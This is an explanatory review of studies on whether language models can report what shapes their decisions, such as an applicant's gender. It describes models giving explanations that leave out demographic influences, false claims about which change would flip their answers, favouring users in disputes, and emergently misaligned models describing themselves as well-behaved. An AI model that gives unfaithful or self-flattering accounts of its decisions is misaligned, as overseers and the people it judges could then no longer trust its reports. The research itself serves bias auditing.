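In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 forecasting questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. The outcomes of some questions were probably in the models' training data, while others were resolved too late for that. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, so the models probably did better on the first set because they had seen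 the outcomes in training. About 98% of the reasoning the models wrote under this instruction didn't refer to later events, but their forecasts were still more accurate than they would have been without knowledge of those events.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three models could answer as if it were an earlier date. When asked directly about something that happened after that date, the models gave the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When asked about something that a later event had affected, they did so only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model answering as if it were 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hasn't happened yet. By analogy, a model could avoid mentioning Laura's gender and still let assumptions based on it shape the decision.

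But a failure to forget can't fully explain what Christian and Mazor found. In the forecasting tests, the instruction partly worked, bringing the models closer to real ignorance. If Qwen and GPT-4.1 had merely been unable to set race and gender aside, their estimates would have been about as far from the blinded answers as their original decisions were. The estimates were much further away, so the instruction must have introduced an error of its own.

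Part of that error was a stronger tendency to say "yes", which was clear for Qwen under all three instructions and for GPT-4.1 when it was told to ignore race and gender. Christian and Mazor add that the hypothetical question made "yes" much more likely, mostly in cases where the model would have said "no" to the blinded version. Perhaps the mention of discrimination made refusing someone seem riskier, but the experiment can't show this.

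The average distances of 5.46 and 9.24 don't distinguish a constant error from estimates that fail to track the blinded answers. Suppose each of a model's estimates were exactly 5 above its blinded answer. The average distance would be 5, but the estimates would still rank the cases correctly, from the clearest "no" to the clearest "yes", and correlate perfectly with the blinded answers. The shift was larger for cases the model would have refused, which suggests that it wasn't constant and that some information was lost. Correlating the estimates with the blinded answers, which is how Blandfort and Pawar scored their forecasts, would show how much.

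The wording of the question may also be a cause, because the blinded prompts used the plain question and the estimates came from a hypothetical one. Researchers could measure the effect of the hypothetical wording alone by adding it to prompts that never mentioned race or gender. If the answers still moved by several logits, the models' knowledge of race and gender would explain little of the shift.

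Another experiment by Christian and Mazor points in that direction. A user showed the model the full version of the text and asked it to rewrite it without race or gender. The researchers inserted the correct rewrite as if the model had written it, rather than relying on the model to produce one. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer only the rewritten version.

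Race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on either model's answers. Yet the answers still differed from the blinded ones by 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, more than they did with no instruction. GPT-4.1 had become more likely to say "yes" and Qwen less likely. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that a blinded text isn't enough if the model has already seen the full one. The opposite shifts also fit a simpler explanation, that a long conversation about rewriting and imagining changes each model's answers differently. Because consistent group differences were no longer detectable, it is hard to attribute the remaining difference to race and gender.

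Ignoring information is also different from never having had it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) considers a case where a Black person tells a model that a chip is probably red. To avoid using the person's race, the model can disregard only the race, or it can discard the report too. When the prompt didn't describe the person, the model discarded the report in only 13% of sessions. A model that discards both avoids visible bias, but it doesn't reach the judgment it would have reached without knowing the person's race. An instruction to ignore Laura's gender could likewise lead a model to disregard parts of her application that it associates with her gender, such as a career break.

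### Two older models, answering without reasoning

The size of the error in newer models is unknown. Qwen2.5-7B was small even when it came out in 2024, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Neither was trained to predict its own behavior, though Binder and colleagues have shown that such training can help. Both also had to answer in a single word, whereas current models usually reason before they answer.

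It isn't clear that reasoning before answering would help. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, models trained to reason were much better at leaving out the consequences of later events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Li and colleagues found the reverse in their forecasting test, where the reasoning models kept a larger advantage on questions they were supposed to know nothing about. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because a model can work out step by step that the Olympics were due in 2020 but not how confident it would have been about an election if it hadn't known the result. Judging the effect of an applicant's gender on a close decision seems more like the election problem.

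Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the underlying weakness remains, since the leading 2026 models they tested were no better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour. But they asked the models for average gaps across a topic, and nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment, which asked about a particular person, on models of that generation.

### Letting the model ask a copy of itself

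Unlike a person, a model that knows Laura is a woman can consult a copy of itself that doesn't. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, with no access to the conversation, and returns its answer. They described the tool only as a way for the model to test how it would respond without the previous context.

In one case, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether to publish a photographer's picture, and to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the photographer's race and gender. It wrote a description of the case without those details and sent it to a copy of itself, which made a decision. GPT-4.1 saw that decision before giving its own answer, so it no longer had to imagine not knowing the photographer's race and gender.

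The models didn't do this often. The table shows how frequently they used the tool when it was available:

| Prompt | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender absent | 0% | 1% |
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| What if you hadn't known? | 8% | 35% |

Both models sensibly left the tool alone when there was no information to remove, and used it more when they had to set information aside. But when GPT-4.1 had to say what it would have decided without that information, it answered without checking about two times in three, even though it could have used the tool to find out. When told "Do not discriminate", the models made almost no calls, so they evidently didn't treat the instruction as a reason to find out whether they were biased.

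The models also didn't always blind the copy. When told to ignore race and gender or to estimate a decision without them, GPT-4.1 never explicitly mentioned either in its calls. But it used "he" or "she" in 33% of calls under the first instruction and 18% under the second. Qwen used gendered pronouns in 78% and 65% of calls, respectively, and sometimes stated the person's gender outright. At times a model described the case but omitted the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. A copy that receives "she" has information about the applicant's gender, so its answer can't show what the model would have decided without it.

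To find out what models do with a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor took over the redaction. They placed a correct call in the conversation, followed by a "yes" or a "no" from the copy, and measured the model's final answer after each. They combined the two results according to how often the copy would say "yes":

p(final yes) = p(copy yes) × p(final yes, after a "yes") + p(copy no) × p(final yes, after a "no")

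For instance, suppose the copy outputs "yes" 30% of the time, and the model then gives the same output as the copy 95% of the time, whether that is "yes" or "no". The model's final chance of "yes" is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 32%, almost the same as the copy's. If the copy's output had no effect on the model, the model's chance of "yes" would stay at its original value.

Both models overwhelmingly deferred to the blinded answers. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than under any other method or with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The models still mostly deferred when they weren't instructed to avoid bias, but less reliably.

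This success is little evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that always repeats the copy's answer will match the blinded decision by construction. It could repeat the same answer from a stranger just as well. The experiment does show that the models could give the right answer once someone supplied it, so their earlier errors weren't due to a refusal to depart from their original decisions.

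In a parallel experiment, Christian and Mazor described 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up, from both sides, and varied which side belonged to the user. Both models favoured the user. When told not to, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other side, as it had overcorrected in the scholarship question. Both models mostly accepted the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, but more readily when it favoured the user. Qwen accepted 94% of favourable verdicts and 89% of unfavourable ones, and GPT-4.1 accepted 83% and 76%.

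Christian and Mazor call this knowing bias, because the model had the unbiased verdict in its input and overrode it. "Knowing" may be too strong. The word "woman" was also in the input for the hiring-style questions, and having a word in the input doesn't establish that a model represents its effect. The procedure does produce a written record of what the model removed, what the copy answered and whether the model followed that answer, which anyone can read without relying on the model's description of itself.

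### What a blinded copy can and cannot tell an employer

Developers can make the same comparison without relying on the model that made the decision. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model rewrites a conversation in neutral terms and a fresh copy answers the rewritten version. Comparing the new answer with the original can expose demographic bias or a tendency to agree with the user. The rewriting model is instructed to keep identity information where it is relevant, such as a medical risk factor. Hiding demographic details isn't always the right standard, since a patient's age, for example, matters in an emergency department. When Young and Matthews removed age, name and gender, all five models agreed less often with the urgency level that hospital staff had assigned, though for Gemini-3-Flash the drop was less than one percentage point.

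The copy also has to receive the actual case, so an employer who wants to know about Laura needs to run Laura's application. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict models' demographic gaps by testing them on newly written scenarios of the same kind, but the results correlated with the gaps on the original questions at only +0.14. A model's treatment of one invented applicant is therefore a poor guide to its treatment of another.

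Even then, a single blinded run gives one "yes" or "no", which may differ from the original decision by chance. It also removes her gender instead of changing it, so it can't show whether a man would have done better.

An employer who can run the blinded version has little need to ask the model for a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their own tests of such predictions, and see more value in explanations that point to a cause nobody had thought of. A blinded copy can't reveal such a cause, because someone must first decide what to remove. If Laura lost her interview because of her postcode, a copy given everything except her gender would reject her too.

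## Whether models know which change to a case would reverse their decision

An employer who can't guess why a model rejected Laura could ask it what change to her application would have gotten her an interview. If the model answers that two more years of experience would have been enough, the employer can check this self-report by adding the two years and running the application again in a new conversation. Unlike a blinded run, the answer could point to a cause that nobody had suspected.

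### The smallest change that would flip a decision

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Harry Mayne of the University of Oxford and six colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which change to a case would reverse their decision. They used three tasks with few enough possible cases to list them all. In the income task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age and level of education. With ages from 17 to 96 and 24 levels of education, there were 80 × 24 = 1,920 cases. The model's answers to all of them showed the researchers exactly where "no" turned into "yes". The predictions didn't have to be right about real incomes, because the researchers were testing the model's knowledge of its own answers.

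The model then had to revise each case so that it would have given the opposite answer. A revision is valid if the model does give the opposite answer when it sees the revised case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no other valid case is closer to the original. The researchers measured closeness like this, where p is the number of features:

distance = (1/p) × Σ |change in a feature| / (range of that feature)

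Making someone eight years older without changing their education gives ½ × 8/79, or about 0.05. The largest possible distance is 1.

In one version of the test, the models could make any change they liked. In the other, they had to make the smallest change that would flip their answer, and the prompt explained how to calculate distance. The table shows averages over the seven models:

| Task | Features | Valid, any change | Valid, smallest change requested | Found the smallest valid change when asked |
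|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age, education | 97% | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 96% | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 98% | 27% | 14% |

The high scores in the "any change" column are less impressive because a model can earn them by proposing extreme changes. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in the dataset. A hiring model could similarly answer that it would have interviewed Laura if she had a doctorate and twenty years of experience. That is probably true, but the employer wouldn't learn from it what counted against her.

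When the models had to find the smallest change, almost two-thirds of their claims on the income task were false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 67% of its claims valid, compared with about 10% for the two DeepSeek models. The models usually changed too little, so they claimed that a small difference would have flipped their decision when it wouldn't have. This is the opposite of a false denial. An applicant who relied on such a claim could spend a year gaining the missing experience and then be rejected again.

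The researchers ruled out two simple explanations: that the models' decisions were too unstable to predict, and that the models couldn't calculate distances. When the income task was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid revisions remained invalid in all 50 versions. In a test of distance calculation, o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials. The models may not have tried to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly considered how it would answer a revised case, and it often wrote as if another system were making the decision. But telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on the house-price task only from 21% to 23%.

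This is weak evidence about demographic attributes. Sex appears only in the heart-disease task, where switching it adds ¼ to the distance, as much as raising someone's blood pressure from the lowest value in the dataset to the highest. A model that followed the instructions would therefore change blood pressure instead of sex whenever a modest change in blood pressure was enough to flip its answer, even if switching sex would also have flipped it. Age appears in two tasks, but each score covers a whole revision, so the scores don't separate the effect of age from the effects of other attributes.

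Locating a threshold is also harder than judging one named change, such as whether Laura would have got the interview as a man. But models can fail to judge a named change too. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models whether their verdicts on personal disputes would change without the user's opinion. Before any training on this task, Qwen3-8B said "yes" every time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B said "no" every time. The verdict would have changed in half of the cases, and neither model's answers helped identify which.

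### Predicting the next decision from an explanation

In a later study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with a less demanding test. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. They assembled 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover, as well as moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. Except in the dilemmas, the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

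Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the first case and explained its decision. Another model then predicted what the first model would decide in the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The researchers used five such predictors and averaged their accuracy. They call their score Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

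NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. The predictors gained 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7%. This means the explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. A score of zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions worse.

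All 18 models had positive scores overall, from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models' explanations scored poorly, but beyond a modest size, greater capability brought no clear benefit. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, outscored Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both at 28.4%.

The score also depends on the predictors. The two that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 percentage points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. When a model's answer stayed the same in the second case, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. So an explanation may help partly by making the first answer seem unlikely to change, whether or not it gives the real reasons.

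Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answer to a second case. The explanations also reduced a tendency to repeat the model's original answer, which makes it less likely that explanations work only by discouraging predictions of change. The size of the benefit depended on how Hong and Roth constructed the second case.

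A predictor can also do well while mostly ignoring the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of simpler programs that sort texts into categories. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions. NSG subtracts how well the predictors do without the explanation, so this kind of success doesn't raise the score. But if the predictors fail to use helpful information in an explanation, the score will be too low.

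In less orderly settings, the benefit can disappear. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain odd behaviour in real conversations, such as a mistake about what a piece of code does. None of five predictors did better with these explanations than with the conversation alone, unless the Qwen models had first been specially trained. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A row in a table has few possible causes, while almost any phrase in a long conversation could be one. A loan application form is more like the table, and a résumé with a cover letter is somewhere in between.

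An explanation can have a high NSG and still be incomplete. If education decides most cases and sex decides a few, an explanation that mentions only education will still help an observer predict most decisions, so the model could score well without ever reporting the influence of sex.

### A model's own explanation and another model's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues sorted the models into five families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

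In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, whereas Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors correctly expected GPT-5.2 to change its answer when they were given its own explanation, but all five got its second answer wrong when they were given Claude's explanation of the same first answer.

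In all five families, models' own explanations were better on average than those written by other models. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, whose own explanations scored 35.9% against 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't write out reasoning before answering. Some of the other models do, and they could have drawn on that reasoning in their explanations, while the models they were compared with couldn't see it.

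The advantage is real but small, since other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. A model could also have this advantage without detecting what caused a particular decision. If GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign, that tendency will affect both its predictions and its explanations of why employees leave. Its explanation would then reflect the general tendency, much as people's theories about their own behaviour can happen to be right. The rival models had also been given only one of its decisions. When Karvonen and colleagues gave a rival the same large record of a model's behaviour to learn from, as described earlier, the model had no advantage in predicting itself.

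A model's outlook is a good guide to its decisions when the two agree. But if a model favours women while endorsing equal treatment, an explanation based on its outlook would miss this demographic bias.

### When the changed feature is race, sex or age

Mayne and colleagues describe one explanation that failed in this way. In a moral dilemma, a car could either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not actively intervening. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The explanation implied that GPT-5.2 would still continue, and all five predictors expected it to, but it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

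Each model answered each case only once, so either reversal could be due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for two models making the same reversal. The researchers selected this example because it was striking. But explanations were generally much less useful in the moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The explanations of all the Gemma 3 models made predictions about the dilemmas significantly worse. The dilemmas also varied in other ways, such as the age and social status of the potential victims, so gender alone can't account for the low score.

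The income dataset points the other way. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. They then checked whether this happened more often when a particular feature differed between the two cases:

relative risk = (share of highly misleading explanations when the feature changed) / (share when it did not)

The ratio was about 1.0 for sex, race and age, about 1.3 for occupation, and either 1.4 or 1.6 for education (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how complicated factors affect a decision, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

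If sex had often decided these predictions and the models had routinely concealed it, the ratio for sex should have been above 1. The ratio of 1.0 is therefore some evidence against widespread concealment in this task. But it means only that highly misleading explanations, which made up 6% to 9% of the total for the leading models, were no more common when sex changed. Some explanations may still have been misleading about sex. The ratio also doesn't show that the models could have reported an influence of sex. If sex hardly ever affected their predictions, leaving it out was correct, and the ratio would be near 1 whether or not they could have reported such an influence.

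The ratio could also hide a real effect. Because the cases in a pair differ in at most two features, a pair that differs in sex can differ in only one other feature, while the remaining pairs can differ in two. In this invented example, the explanations never admit to the influence of sex:

| Pairs | Misleading about other features | Misleading about sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex changed | 5% | 3% | 8% |
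| Sex did not change | 8% | 0% | 8% |

The relative risk is 8% / 8% = 1.0, even though the explanations left out every effect of sex. There is no sign that the real data look like this, but ruling it out would require pairs that differ only in sex, along with a count of how often the explanation mentioned sex when the answer flipped.

The task may also have made the models more likely to disclose the role of sex. They had to guess whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Women earned less than men on average, so a model can mention sex as a statistical clue without admitting unfairness. In a hiring decision, giving an applicant's sex as a reason would mean admitting discrimination. The same model might therefore explain the role of sex openly when guessing income but leave it out when explaining a hiring decision.

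### Biases that models leave out of their reasons

Evidence from decisions about applicants is less reassuring. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. The models wrote out their reasoning before each decision. To choose which factors to test, the researchers had a language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggest what might influence the outcome. It then wrote paired versions of the applications for each suggestion, up to 2,500 pairs per task. The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction but the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

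Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where that sentence changed its decision. In its reasoning about one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the finances were identical.

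All the unmentioned gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities, by 1.5 to 6 points. The method also found factors that earlier studies hadn't looked for. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models did. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention wasn't always an admission of influence, and in loan decisions Grok often brought up an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions, and excluded factors that a model mentioned too often. Their method would therefore tend to filter out false denials, such as when a model writes that gender was not a factor but changing the gender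 flips its decision. This means the study measures how often models leave their biases unmentioned rather than how often they deny them.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning in their hiring tests for keywords and had GPT-4o read it too, but found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of them. The prompts had told the models not to discriminate, so a model that cited either would have been admitting that it had broken its instructions.

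Writing out reasons can also change the decision. When the prompt described the employer as Meta, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered immediately, but showed no measurable racial bias if they reasoned first. The bias returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer may therefore measure a bias in immediate answers that is absent when the model reasons first, and in that case an explanation that doesn't mention the bias would be accurate.

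A model's failure to mention a bias is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than a false denial. Suppose a model accepts Laura's borderline job application, but would have rejected it if she had lacked excellent references or had been a man. If the model cites only her references, its explanation is true but incomplete, and it may still be able to report the influence of her gender. If the employer asks whether her gender made a difference and the model answers no, that answer is false.

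Neither study asked the models which changes would reverse their decisions. For each of the 63 résumés, researchers could send Claude 4 Sonnet one more message asking whether it would have decided differently if the name had suggested another race or gender. The correct answer would be "yes" every time, except where the decision flipped by chance. Researchers would also have to ask about résumés on which the decision stayed the same, because otherwise a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

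## Whether models can describe tendencies and weights they learned in training

Models rarely cite race or gender when they explain a decision, but they might still be able to report that influence if asked the right way. The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tune a model and then ask it about the change. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the change, which is too new for the model's training data to include a description of it.

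These experiments mostly implant harmless or odd tendencies, such as a preference for risky choices or small apartments. Demographic bias could be harder to report because it is unintended and often small, and because developers have trained models in how to talk about it.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the two-predictor test of privileged access, used very simple questions. For example, a model sees the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", has to name the next country, and answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, it has to give the second letter of the answer it would produce for that list, so the correct prediction is "o". Asking for the whole answer would be too easy, because the model could ignore the question about itself and continue the list. In other questions, the model had to predict whether it would give an even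 number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six kinds of task, and tested it on six others. They also trained rival models on the same examples:

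| Model to be predicted | Its own predictions before training | Its own predictions after training | A rival's predictions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, was less than one percentage point more accurate than the models it was compared with.

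In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed some of its answers to other prompts. Where an answer had changed, the model's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new answers. A model that had only memorised facts about its behaviour would have kept predicting the old answers.

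Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by starting to compute the answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why accuracy fell sharply for later words in the answer. GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 61.6% of the time, its second 15.1% and its third 8.6%.

A hiring decision can be a single word, so length needn't stop a model from simulating what it would decide about Laura if she were Daniel. But to report whether her gender mattered, the model would have to compare two simulated decisions. Of the tasks Binder and colleagues tried, the ones that most resemble a question about demographic influence came from their earlier experiments. They asked models to predict whether a biasing text in the prompt would sway their answer, and whether a user asking "Are you sure?" would. Most models did no better than always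 guessing the most common outcome, and Binder and colleagues left these questions out of the main study.

More recent models may have some of this ability without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own answer and recognising which of several similar questions had produced that answer. On average, each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it. But the other models had no record of its earlier answers, so this test is easier to pass than Binder's or the one in which Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage.

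One of the four tasks required models to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decisions, but their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a different explanation. Asking for a prediction made that model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. A more careful answer would be closer to the one the model gives after reasoning, even if the model had no access to its later decisions.

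### Naming a tendency learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a general tendency, such as choosing the riskier or the safer option, without naming the tendency. In new conversations without examples, the models could say whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. This ability is called behavioural self-awareness. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have had access to the tendency itself, or that the training that made them take risks may also have made them describe themselves as risk-takers.

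A demographic version of this test would fine-tune a model on hiring decisions that favour women, then ask it which gender it favours. The model could well answer correctly, since the tendency would be consistent and new. But models that can report a learned attitude to risk may not be able to report a learned gender bias. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small modification to a model is enough to produce this kind of self-awareness, and that the internal representations behind it are specific to one subject area.

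Tendencies that arise as a side effect of training are a closer match for demographic bias. One such effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects as well. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure computer code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were on 320 prompts, some of which invited stereotyping, and had the models rate themselves. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

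| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 model versions, the rank correlation between the two scores was .79. Nobody had told the models that they had become harmful, and the training examples contained no statements about their character.

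The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, the third row gives reason for caution about self-ratings. Training on correct trivia answers undid roughly four-fifths of the rise in the self-rating but less than half of the rise in harmfulness. The mismatch came from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings fell almost to their original level while their answers remained harmful. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models, which stopped agreeing with stereotypes after alignment training but kept reproducing them.

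A later paper, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), found a sharper mismatch between how models described themselves and how they behaved. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet when these three models answered each test question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The questions covered stereotypes and discrimination, among other subjects.

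These three models also failed to recognise their worst answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick which of two answers it would be more likely to give, it picked its own answer 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

The models' answers depended on the form of the question. On the graded self-rating, the same three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models gave themselves similar ratings. The three models therefore had some information about the change, but it did not show at all when they chose between two descriptions. Likewise, a model might deny gender bias when asked a yes-or-no question but give itself a slightly raised score on a scale.

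None of these results shows that a model can report a small gap between groups. The harmful answers included openly discriminatory text, which is much easier to notice than a hiring model's slight bias toward one gender. The scores also combined discrimination with violence, crime and dangerous advice, so the self-ratings can't show whether the models could accurately report discrimination in particular.

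### Reporting the weight of each factor

A model guessing whether it is risk-seeking or risk-averse will be right half the time. Plunkett and colleagues set a much harder test by asking a model to report how heavily it weighted each of five factors in a decision.

They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. For each chooser, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The chooser then always took the option with the higher score:

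score = Σ (weight of an attribute × the option's value on that attribute)

If Macbeth's weight for size was −80, he preferred small condos, other things being equal. The weights were random, so he was as likely to prefer small condos as large ones, and common sense was no help in guessing which he preferred.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each chooser. The training text did not include the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each chooser. From these, the researchers estimated the weights the model was using by logistic regression, as Wang and colleagues did with hiring choices. The estimates correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly.

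Next, in fresh conversations, the models had to imagine making another choice as Macbeth but report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They never saw their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them. The researchers averaged ten such reports per chooser and compared them with the weights estimated from the choices, not with the random weights they had started from.

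In a second round of fine-tuning, they trained the models on accurate reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they had the models choose and report on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences they had never learned, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The table shows the correlations between reported and actual weights:

| Preferences | Training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
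|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | Choices only | .54 | .50 |
| Implanted | Choices and accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Not implanted | Choices only | .46 | .40 |
| Not implanted | Choices and accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

The original models, which had not learned the preferences, gave reports that correlated with the implanted weights at only .10 and −.01, so the fine-tuned models' accuracy came from what they had learned rather than from guessing well about condos. After training on accurate reports, the fine-tuned models came close to the best results for people, which are about .80 for choosing a home.

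This is the strongest evidence that a model can report the kind of quantity needed to answer a question about gender bias, but the reports are still imprecise. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and .75 means about 56%. If the actual weights are spread as evenly between −100 and +100 as the random ones were, even a correlation of .75 leaves a typical error of about 38 points. Demographic weights are usually much smaller than the weight on work experience, as in Wang and colleagues' hiring study, so reports with errors this large could correctly rank experience first and still get the direction of a gender bias wrong.

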